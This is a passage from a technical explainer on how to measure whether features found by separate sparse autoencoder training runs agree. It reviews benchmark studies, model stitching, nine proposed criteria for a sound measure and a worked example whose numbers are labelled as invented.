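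Cao and colleagues ran a version of this test between layers, replacing features with their matches from another layer and measuring the loss and explained variance. They interpret good results as evidence that the features have similar functional roles, but that interpretation requires comparing replacement with removal. For features from different seeds, Gerasimov and colleagues cite an anonymous 2026 benchmark, *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, which uses ablation and substitution to test matching methods, including cosine similarity and optimal transport. This kind of benchmark can show which method finds the best substitutes, whereas a match rate only measures how many pairs a method accepts.

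In a steering test, the researcher adds the same amount of each decoder direction to activations on which neither feature fires. The signs have to be right. Bal's first implementation ignored them and measured one feature's effect as exactly zero. Steering tests only the decoder. In Bal's toy network, five matches never fired on the feature they matched, so removing them had no effect, but steering with them still changed the intended output 143 to 310 times as much as the other outputs. Two features with a cosine near 1 are almost guaranteed to agree in steering, so the test is more informative for pairs near the matching threshold.

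We can compare explanations by having a language model describe one feature from the texts that activate it, then use that description to predict where the feature's partner fires on new text. The predictions should be almost as accurate for the partner as for the original feature, and much more accurate than for the controls. This test is stricter than checking whether two descriptions sound alike, since vague descriptions often do.

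Accurate descriptions of both features don't show that the features do the same work. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features recurred across seeds, but the features' descriptions could still predict their firing well.

### Similar benchmark scores, few shared features

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs that perform alike also share features. They trained four types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, with dictionaries of about 16,000 or 65,000 features. The reference SAEs had a budget of 500 million activations. The others had 5, 25 or 50 million, drawn at random from the same kind of text.

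They scored the SAEs on eight measures from SAEBench:

| Measure | What it tests | Effect of less data |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | whether the model still predicts text well from the reconstruction | small gap at 5 million, almost none from 25 million |
| Sparse probing | whether a single feature can identify a given concept | little change |
| Absorption | whether other features take over part of a concept's main feature | no consistent trend, often better |
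| AutoInterp | whether a description predicts where a feature fires | no consistent trend |
| Spurious correlation removal | whether removing features stops a classifier using an irrelevant cue | moderate, no consistent trend |
| Targeted probe perturbation | whether removing one class's features affects only that class | little change |
| RAVEL | whether an intervention changes one attribute and leaves others alone | no consistent trend |
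| Unlearning | whether suppressing features removes knowledge of one subject only | varies widely, also with the type of SAE |

In one ReLU SAE on Gemma, for example, the 5-million version recovered 0.993 of the loss, against 0.995 for the reference. It did slightly worse on AutoInterp (0.703 against 0.712) and better on RAVEL (0.657 against 0.641). The largest of these gaps was in sparse probing, where it scored 0.756 against 0.805.

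Selecting activations far apart from one another raised the AutoInterp score in 79% of comparisons with random selection but made reconstruction worse. A higher benchmark score can therefore reflect a skewed training sample.

Ghosh and colleagues then matched each smaller-budget SAE to its reference, using Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. They also report how many features meet its first condition, that the encoder and decoder matchings choose the same partner, whatever the cosines. The results for Gemma are:

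| SAE type | Activations | Same partner | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.15% | 28.42% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.06% | 41.13% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.28% | 47.26% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.61% | 2.20% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.15% | 16.94% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.47% | 28.86% |

A feature's encoder and decoder agree on a partner if both are most similar to the same candidate, but a strict match requires the vectors to be close. If both have a cosine of 0.4 with one candidate and 0.1 with all the others, they agree on the partner, but 84% of each vector's squared length is orthogonal to the candidate's corresponding vector. At 5 million activations, the matched BatchTopK decoders had a mean cosine of 0.454, well above the chance level of about 0.1 but too low to call them the same features.

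Three example pairs from the ReLU SAEs show that matched features can have different meanings. In a pair with a mean cosine below 0.2, one feature fired on the word "average" and the other on mathematical formatting. In a pair between 0.4 and 0.6, one fired on medical topics and the other on mathematics and code. The features had the same meaning only in the pair above 0.8, where both fired on comparative words, such as those followed by "than".

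These examples also suggest that the SAEs shared their starting weights. In two of the three pairs, the features have the same index in both dictionaries. With independent starting weights and at least 16,384 features, the chance of this is no more than about one in 90 million. Encoder directions usually start as copies of decoder directions, so a trace of a shared starting direction could cause two features to be paired in both matchings even after their meanings have diverged. One of the two same-index pairs is the pair with a cosine below 0.2. Shared starting weights would tend to raise agreement, so SAEs trained from independent ones might have even fewer features in common.

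It is less certain that the amount of data caused the rise from 2% to 29%. The paper describes the number of training steps as fixed and each selected activation as used once, but these descriptions conflict. With batches of 2,048, 5 million activations last only about 2,400 steps, and 500 million last about 244,000. If the smaller budgets also meant shorter training, that could explain part of the rise. Comparing two runs on 500 million activations with different seeds would show how high the match rate can go, since even full training may leave many features unmatched.

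Two SAEs can score almost the same on reconstruction and several other tests while sharing few features, so similar benchmark scores don't show that their features agree. Many of these tests require only that each dictionary have some features that do the job, not that the features be the same. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features of a small-data run and a full-data run converge as both datasets grow. Their proof assumes that the training objective has a single best dictionary and that training finds it, and a good benchmark score doesn't establish either condition.

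### Features just below the cutoff

Functional comparisons can also understate agreement. An attribution graph is a table of how strongly each feature at one layer affects each feature at the next. Li calculates it as

$$W = E\,J\,D$$

where $D$ contains the decoder directions at the earlier layer and $E$ the encoder directions at the later one. $J$ describes how the model itself passes on a small change, so it is the same for every SAE. Suppose run A's directions are exact combinations of run B's, so that $E_A = N E_B$ and $D_A = D_B M$. Run A's graph is then

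$$W_A = N E_B\,J\,D_B M = N\,W_B\,M$$

The graph therefore transfers between seeds without one-to-one matching, although in practice the combinations are approximate. In the previous section, they rebuilt 85% of the graph for run A's active features, but only 47% when run B was limited to its own active features.

The drop comes from how TopK works. If it keeps 32 features, the 32nd might have an encoder score of 1.01 and the 33rd a score of 1.00. The 32nd gets a coefficient of 1.01 and the 33rd gets zero. So two runs can detect the same content almost equally strongly while only one includes it in its graph.

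To test this explanation, Li restored the tenth of run B's inactive features that were closest to the cutoff. This recovered 73% of the drop, bringing the score to about 75%, while restoring a random tenth recovered only 11%. However, a tenth of the inactive features is about 1,600, or 50 times the number active at once, so "just below the cutoff" describes them loosely. Sharing starting weights did little to prevent the drop, which was 34 points for the two runs that shared them and 38 points for different seeds.

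The cutoff also makes the next layer's active features a poor measure of what a feature does. Removing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases in public TopK SAEs. The features that switched on or off accounted for most of the change in the coefficients, but much of that change doesn't reach the output. On a grammar task, Li predicted how an intervention would change the model's preference between two verb forms. The method that better predicted the next layer's coefficients had an average error of 0.285 on the output, compared with 0.146 for a simpler method that ignored the switching and 0.237 for predicting no change. Two features can therefore switch different features on and off at the next layer and still have similar effects on the model's output.

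When comparing graphs, researchers can address this problem by using encoder scores from before the selection or by reporting results with and without the features near the cutoff. For claims about behaviour, comparing outputs directly is safer.

### When a loose test finds agreement everywhere

Comparing outputs can also mislead, because many different interventions can cause a change of the same size. Suppose a model gives four possible next tokens equal probability. Removing one feature lowers the first token's score by 1, and removing another lowers the third token's score by 1. Both removals move the output distribution by exactly the same amount, but the changes in the scores have a correlation of −0.33. Measuring only the size of the change would make these features look equivalent. In a dictionary of thousands of features, almost every feature has an unrelated counterpart whose removal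 changes the loss by nearly the same small amount.

Model stitching joins the early layers of one network, the sender, to the later layers of another, the receiver, through a small trainable map. When the combined network performs as well as the receiver, researchers have often concluded that the two networks represent similar information.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks that clearly do different work. One sender had learned only to recognise background colours, and the receiver only to recognise grey handwritten digits. They trained and tested the map between them on plain coloured images without digits. The stitched network was 100% accurate, compared with 99% for the receiver on its own task. They also replaced the sender with random noise arranged in one cluster per class. When they stitched this noise into the later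 layers of a network trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, accuracy was again 100%, compared with 76% for the original network.

A little algebra explains why this is possible. If the sender's classes form ten tight clusters with linearly independent centres $c_1, \dots, c_{10}$, there is always a matrix $W$ with

$$W c_k = t_k \qquad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, 10$$

for any targets $t_k$. The map can therefore send each cluster to wherever the receiver expects the desired class. Smith and colleagues even stitched a digit classifier to itself so that it labelled every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. Success shows that the sender separates the classes, but not how it does so. Stitching doesn't always succeed, however. The noise reached less than 5% when they stitched it into the earliest layers of the ImageNet network.

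Balogh and Jelasity (2025), in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, trace part of the problem to training the map for accuracy. When they stitched layers within a single network, a layer came out as most similar to itself in only 64% of cases for a convolutional network and 24% for a vision transformer. The map often produced activations that led to the right answer but were unlike any the receiver normally gets. When they instead fitted the map to reproduce the receiver's own activations, every layer was most similar to itself.

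Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, add a test for information that the sender does not represent. They start from random noise and adjust it until the sender represents it almost exactly like a real image. For a colour-based sender, such an image could have the right colour but no recognisable digit. They then train the map on these images, with the receiver's own responses as the target. If the receiver depends on shapes that the sender does not represent, the map works badly on ordinary images. This stricter test separated networks that had scored as similar under ordinary stitching.

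Swapping features between separate models requires a trained map, but swapping between two SAEs on the same layer does not. The map should be fitted to activations instead of to the loss, on different text from the test. The check on ignored information also applies to features. One can edit a text in ways that leave a feature's firing unchanged, such as replacing names or rewording a sentence, and see whether the matched feature's firing also stays the same.

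## Criteria for a sound measure, and a comparison reported in full

No accepted standard exists for measuring agreement between SAEs, though two published lists of criteria come close. Joshi and colleagues proposed four properties for scores that compare a model's outputs with known factors. None of the six scores they rated had all four, and MCC, the most common score in the 62 papers they reviewed, had none. Chanin listed five properties for SAE benchmarks. For example, a score should rise with the SAE's true quality and stay the same when someone repeats the evaluation with a new seed.

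Both studies relied on cases with a known answer. Joshi and colleagues computed the outputs directly from the factors instead of training a model, so training could not explain a wrong score. The same idea works for SAEs and takes very little effort. A researcher can change a copy of a trained SAE in a known way and compare it with the original.

### Nine proposed criteria

The criteria below are a proposal, not an established standard. Each comes with a failure that motivates it and a test with a known answer.

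1. The measure states which changes it ignores, and ignores no others. CKA ignores every rotation, and PW-MCC ignores the sign of a direction, which matters in most SAEs. To test this, shuffle the features of a copy, which should leave the score at 1. Then reverse half of the decoder directions. PW-MCC is still 1, but a measure that respects sign should drop to about a half.

2. It is 0 at chance and 1 for a shuffled copy, at any width or sample size. In the earlier toy case, a score of 0.63 looked like partial success although random directions would get about 0.6. The test is to replace the whole dictionary with random directions that have the activations' covariance, at several widths and with several sample sizes. The score should stay near 0 throughout.

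3. It falls in proportion to the share of features that someone replaces. If a quarter of the features in a 768-dimensional dictionary become random directions, those features still find partners with a cosine of about 0.14. PW-MCC is therefore 0.785, and rescaling it for chance gives the correct 0.75. CKA on feature activations fails this test badly, because its result depends on how often the replaced features fire.

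4. It separates mixed or split features from absent ones. Suppose one copy replaces a fifth of its features, taken in perpendicular pairs, with the mixtures $0.8d_1 + 0.6d_2$ and $0.6d_1 + 0.8d_2$. Another copy replaces 4.7% of its features with random directions. PW-MCC is 0.96 for both. Rebuilding each feature of the copy from a single original feature gives 0.93 for the mixed copy and 0.95 for the other. Allowing two original features raises the mixed copy's score to 1.00 and hardly changes the other.

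5. A few features or inputs cannot decide the result. The earlier pair of dictionaries, with 10 common features that match and 1,000 rare ones that don't, is a ready-made test. The correct match rate is 1%, but CKA on feature activations is 0.99. Nearest-neighbour matching has a different weakness. When Bal looked for 83 concepts in a public GPT-2 SAE, a handful of decoder directions were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts.

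6. It handles unequal widths and reports both directions. Let dictionary B contain all of A's features and an equal number of random ones. The share of A found in B should be 1, and the share of B found in A should be 0.5. For dictionaries of unequal width, the general formula that Song and colleagues give for MCC averages over the smaller one, so it returns 1 and the extra features disappear from the result.

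7. Researchers choose pairs on one sample and score them on another. In the earlier example of 3,000 features that each fire once in 30,000 tokens, about 285 had a perfect match by chance. On a second sample of the same size, the expected number of shared firings among those 285 pairs is 0.01. Scores based only on weights don't use a sample of text, but researchers can still tune SAE settings to raise them. In that case the reported score should come from new seeds that played no part in the tuning.

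8. Its results hold up against a test of function. One of Chanin's deliberately broken SAEs has its decoder directions shuffled and its encoder left alone. Each feature still fires on the same tokens but now adds some other feature's direction. Compared with the original SAE, PW-MCC is 1, and matching by firing pattern also gives 1. But the two matchings pair different features, so swapping a feature for either partner fails. Paulo and Belrose's strict rule catches this, because it requires the encoder and decoder matchings to choose the same partner.

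9. Its uncertainty covers runs. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design from three seeds each. On nine benchmark scores, each seed had a different best variant, so anyone who trained each variant once would have picked a winner largely by luck. As a test, train eight runs of a single method, split them at random into two groups of four, and compare the groups as if they were different methods. A sound procedure should find a significant difference at the 5% level in about one split in twenty.

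### Does agreement track recovery of the true features?

With artificial data, unlike with a language model, we can check whether two runs that agree have also found the right features. Song and colleagues generated data from known features and calculated two scores for each SAE. Recovery is the mean absolute cosine between the SAE's features and the true ones after one-to-one matching. Agreement is PW-MCC, the same calculation between two SAEs.

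When the SAE had the same number of features as the data, the agreement and recovery scores rose and fell together during training. Both approached 1 for TopK SAEs. For standard SAEs, both peaked at about 0.72 and then fell to 0.63. This is the main evidence for using agreement as a stand-in for recovery when the true features are unknown.

The two scores separate when the widths differ:

| SAE features | True features | Recovery | Agreement |
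|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With spare width, an SAE learns several near-copies of each true feature, and different runs end up with different copies. Song and colleagues call this selection ambiguity. Part of the gap between recovery and agreement, however, comes from how many features each one covers. Recovery covers only the 80 SAE features that best match the true ones, while agreement covers all 160. Two features that each have a cosine of 0.95 with the same true feature have a cosine of about $0.95^2 = 0.90$ with each other if their errors are unrelated. If 80 pairs score 0.90, the other 80 must average 0.64 for the overall mean to be 0.77. Surplus features can therefore lower the agreement score even when both runs recovered every true feature, which makes the low score a false failure if the goal is to measure recovery.

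The raw scores for narrow SAEs overstate their performance. In a closely related experiment on 20-dimensional data with the same numbers of features, Song and colleagues got a recovery of 0.74 and an agreement of 0.62. Random directions would score about 0.68 on recovery and between 0.50 and 0.57 on agreement. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, recovery is only about 0.2, and agreement is between 0.1 and 0.25.

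In the same experiment, Song and colleagues sorted the 800 true features into groups whose members occur together. As the number of groups went from 1 to 100, agreement rose from 0.62 to 0.67 while recovery stayed at about 0.74. A small rise in PW-MCC is therefore not enough to show that a method finds more true features.

### Larger artificial tests

In 8 or 20 dimensions, chance levels are high and every feature overlaps with many others. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more realistic test, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Most features are rare. About two thirds of them all belong to trees, in which a specific feature such as "dog" can fire only when a general one such as "animal" does. The SAEs have 4,096 features, on the assumption that SAEs for language models also have fewer features than there are true ones.

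No type of SAE recovered the features fully. The best type, the Matryoshka SAE, trains nested groups of features so that the first few reconstruct as much as possible on their own. Its features detected the true features with an F1 score of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the same activations with the correct labels averaged 0.97, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not capture.

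Reconstruction was a poor guide to recovery. MP-SAEs, which choose their active features one at a time, explained the most variance but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, MP-SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well. Bal found the same conflict in the toy network from the previous section. A TopK SAE with 13 active features recovered 11% of the true features. One with four recovered all of them, but its reconstruction error was 34 times as high. On a different artificial dataset, three of the four SAE types that Korznikov and colleagues tested recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

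Recovering directions is also different from detecting when a feature is present. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made each feature's strength vary more across inputs, every SAE type matched the true directions better but detected the features less accurately. A comparison of two runs should therefore report agreement in directions and agreement in firing separately.

The most consistent type of SAE may not be the one that recovers the most. On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.82 for TopK SAEs and 0.63 for Matryoshka SAEs, the type that did best on SynthSAEBench. The two studies used different data and settings, so this is only a hint. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five seeds of every SAE, so someone could test directly whether agreement between those seeds predicts recovery.

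### How two runs can make the same mistake

Song and colleagues describe agreement as a practical lower bound on recovery, and in their experiments it was. It doesn't have to be. Suppose there are two perpendicular features, "animal" along $(1,0)$ and "dog" along $(0,1)$. Half of the animals are dogs, so activations that involve an animal are $(1,0)$ or $(1,1)$ equally often. If an SAE has room for only one feature and no bias, the direction with the lowest reconstruction error is the top eigenvector of the average of $xx^\top$:

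$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = (0.85,\ 0.53)$$

Every successful training run converges to this direction, whatever the seed. Agreement between runs is therefore 1.00, but the direction's cosine with the true "animal" feature is only 0.85. The mixture is optimal under the training objective even though it is not one of the true features.

Real SAEs have thousands of features, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that the same incentive applies whenever an SAE has fewer features than the data. Making features in SynthSAEBench more correlated raised explained variance for most SAE types and slightly lowered their accuracy as detectors. Comparing more seeds can't expose this kind of error, because training creates the same incentive for every seed. Comparing different types of SAE helps with errors specific to one type, but nearly all types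 minimise reconstruction error, so they could still share this one. Varying the width is more informative, because if "animal" is a mixture, its direction should move towards $(1,0)$ once a wider SAE has room for a separate "dog" feature.

### Benchmarks need checking too

Chanin's audit of SAEBench suggests that a good benchmark score may not be an adequate substitute for a test of function. Part of the audit scored 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench and a perfect SAE built from the true features. On the spurious correlation removal test, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. When the test deleted 500 features instead of the usual 10, its rank correlation with recovery was −0.64, so SAEs with better recovery tended to score worse. Targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with recovery at its usual setting.

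Sparse probing did much better, with a correlation of up to 0.87. But in its easiest version, nearly every trained SAE was over 99% accurate, even though their recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A benchmark like this can confirm that an SAE works without showing which of two SAEs is better.

From repeated evaluations of an unchanged SAE, Chanin also calculated the smallest difference between two single scores that would be reliable. These thresholds help to interpret the gaps that Ghosh and colleagues found between SAEs trained on 5 million and 500 million activations:

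| Benchmark | Gap between the two SAEs | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with one feature | 0.049 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| AutoInterp | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The AutoInterp gap could be noise from the evaluation alone. The other two gaps are probably real differences between these particular SAEs, but retraining with a new seed might change them, because the thresholds don't cover variation between training runs. Chanin also measured the thresholds on a different SAE for the same layer, so they are only approximate here.

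### No single measure meets all the criteria

The table rates six measures on seven of the criteria. Most ratings are inferred from how each measure works, because nobody has run all the tests on all of them. The table leaves out separate samples and uncertainty over runs because they depend on how researchers use a measure.

| Criterion | PW-MCC | Nearest-neighbour match rate | Matched firing correlation | Rebuilding from a few features | CKA of feature activations | Swap test |
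|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores only what it should | no: ignores sign | mostly: ignores duplicates | yes | yes | no: ignores rotation | no: ignores changes that leave the loss the same |
| 0 at chance, 1 for a copy | after rescaling | yes, in high dimensions | after rescaling | after rescaling | after rescaling | yes |
| Falls in proportion | after rescaling | yes | after rescaling | after rescaling | no | no |
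| Separates mixed from absent | no | no | no | yes | no | only when swapping groups |
| A few features or inputs can't decide it | yes | unless many features share a partner | no, for rare features | yes | no | no |
| Reports both directions | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Tests function | no | no | only when features fire | no | no | yes |

Some of these failures are easy to fix. For example, using signed cosines in PW-MCC solves the problem with signs. Other failures follow from the purpose of the measure. A swap test has to give more weight to features that affect the loss more, so it can't count every feature equally.

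Still, there is a good case for a single headline number. Readers can compare it across papers, whereas researchers who report six measures can emphasise whichever is most flattering. Song and colleagues want papers to report PW-MCC routinely alongside reconstruction and sparsity. In their experience, two or three runs are enough for a stable average. They accept that a one-off study of a single model may do better to use its compute for longer training instead of extra runs.

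A single measure of agreement can become a target to optimize. Suppose a new method gives every run the same random decoder and never trains it. Its PW-MCC is exactly 1, and it could still do well on standard benchmarks. Korznikov and colleagues tested baselines of this general kind, with random directions or random activation patterns. The baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. A researcher who looked only at PW-MCC and these benchmarks could easily prefer the method that had learned no directions.

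A reasonable compromise is to choose one headline number before seeing the results and always publish a few other measures alongside it. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends reporting reconstruction, decoder matching compared with chance, agreement in firing on held-out data, and a check against known features or downstream use together. Rebuilding from a few features is worth adding because none of those four measures distinguishes a mixed feature from an absent one. The best candidate for the headline number is the share of features with a partner that matches in both direction and firing. It is easy to understand, close to zero at chance, and correctly gives zero for the SAE with the shuffled decoder.

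### An invented comparison from start to finish

The numbers in this example are invented. A team wants to know whether most features that TopK SAEs find in one 768-dimensional layer of a language model recur when the SAEs' starting weights and data order change, and whether the recurring features serve the same function. The team decides in advance to ignore only differences in feature order and positive scaling.

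The team chooses the settings using two pilot runs, then discards those runs. It trains four new runs, A to D, each with its own starting weights and data order. Each has 16,384 features, 32 of them active at a time, and trains on 500 million activations, so the average feature fires about 980,000 times. All four explain 88–89% of the variance and have about 16,000 live features. In each of the six pairs of runs, at most three features have their best match at the same index in the other run, so there is no sign of shared starting weights. The match rate rose by less than one percentage point over the last fifth of training.

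A shuffled copy of run A has a match rate of 100% with the original. A copy with a quarter of its features replaced has a match rate of 75%, and a random dictionary with the same covariance as the activations has a match rate of 0%. A copy with only its decoder shuffled also scores 0% when a match requires features to agree in both direction and firing.

**Matching directions.** The team pairs live features one to one by signed decoder cosine. The mean cosine is 0.74, compared with 0.21 for the random dictionary. On a scale where the random dictionary scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1, the mean is $0.53/0.79 = 0.67$. On average, 66% of pairs have a cosine of at least 0.7, 61% reach 0.8, the threshold the team had chosen in advance, and 52% reach 0.9.

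**Checking when features fire.** The team runs 2 million new tokens through all four SAEs, enough for the average feature to fire about 3,900 times. A pair passes if its activations have a correlation of at least 0.5. Of the 61% of features with a partner in direction, 55 points pass, 4 fail and 2 fire too rarely to test. Only 1% of second-best partners pass. The share that matches in both direction and firing is the headline number:

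| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56% | 54% | 55% |
| B | | 57% | 54% |
| C | | | 54% |

The two directions of each comparison differ by less than one point, so the table gives their average. The overall mean is 55%. Leaving out each run in turn gives means of 55.0%, 54.3%, 55.0% and 55.7%, which implies a standard error of 0.8 points. Because there are only four runs, the approximate 95% interval extends 3.2 standard errors either side of the mean, from 52% to 58%.

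The other 39% of features have no single match in direction in the other run. The team tries to rebuild each of them from up to three of the other run's features, with non-negative weights and the same threshold of 0.8. This works for 14 of the 39 percentage points, and for none when the other dictionary is random. For 9 of those 14 points, the combined firing of the pieces also matches the firing of the original feature.

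| Result for a feature | Share of live features |
|---|---|
| One partner matches in direction and firing | 55% |
| One partner matches in direction but not in firing | 4% |
| One partner matches in direction, too rare to test firing | 2% |
| Several features together match in direction and firing | 9% |
| Several features together match in direction only | 5% |
| No match found | 25% |

To test function, the team swaps random groups of 50 features that match in both direction and firing, because single features barely affect the loss. The losses below are averages over the six pairs of runs, measured on tokens not used in the earlier steps. The model's normal loss is 3.000.

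| Intervention | Loss | Swap score |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 50 features | 3.040 | 0 |
| Replace them with their partners | 3.006 | 0.85 |
| Replace them with second-best partners | 3.036 | 0.10 |
| Replace them with random features that fire as often | 3.042 | −0.05 |

Removing 50 features with no match raises the loss an eighth as much, to 3.005. The features that match in both direction and firing account for 88% of all firings, so most of the disagreement is over rare features that have little effect on the model's predictions.

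**Writing it up.** The team's summary could read:

> Across four independently initialised TopK SAEs, an average of 55% of live features (95% interval over runs: 52–58%) had a single partner in another run that matched in direction and firing. A further 9% matched a combination of up to three features, and 25% had no match. Replacing groups of matched features with their partners repaired 85% of the damage from removing them, compared with 10% when second-best partners were used. The SAEs explained 88–89% of the variance. These results cover one layer, one width and one type of SAE, and do not show that the shared features are the model's true features.

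The team could have summarized the same four runs with a CKA of 0.97 between reconstructions, a weighted match rate of 88%, a PW-MCC of 0.74 or a match rate of 52% at a threshold of 0.9. Each figure is accurate, but a reader who saw only one could easily get the wrong impression of how well the runs agree.

### Reading results that conflict

Conflicting scores are often more informative than a single score, because each combination has only a few likely explanations. According to Song and colleagues, good reconstruction with low agreement can mean the SAE has too many active features, so different runs choose among near-duplicates. Poor reconstruction with high agreement can mean it has too few, so all runs find the same incomplete set. They based this on artificial data in which eight features were active at a time. Recovery was highest when the SAE also used eight, and it fell faster below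 eight than above.

| Results | Likely explanations | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| High CKA, low match rate | the runs divide the same content along different axes, or a few strong directions dominate CKA | rebuild features from a few others; recalculate CKA without the largest components |
| High mean cosine, low match rate | many pairs fall just below the threshold | plot the match rate at every threshold |
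| Directions match, firing doesn't | the encoders differ, the signs are opposite, or features narrowly miss the TopK cutoff | signed cosines; encoder scores before the selection |
| Firing matches, directions don't (same model) | the features occur together, or fire too rarely to judge | more tokens; correlation within one type of token |
| Most of A is in B, but little of B is in A | B is wider or has finer features | rebuild each dictionary from the other |
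| High weighted match rate, low unweighted one | common features recur and rare ones don't | match rates for each range of frequencies |
| Good reconstruction, low agreement | training was too short, or there are too many active features or too much width | agreement over training; fewer active features |
| Poor reconstruction, high agreement | too few active features, or a shared start | more active features; matches at the same index |
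| Similar benchmark scores, low match rate | different features do equally well on the benchmark | swap matched features |
| Agreement jumps early in training, then falls | the training recipe revived dead features, as in the "phantom consistency" that Liu describes | measure again long after the last revival |
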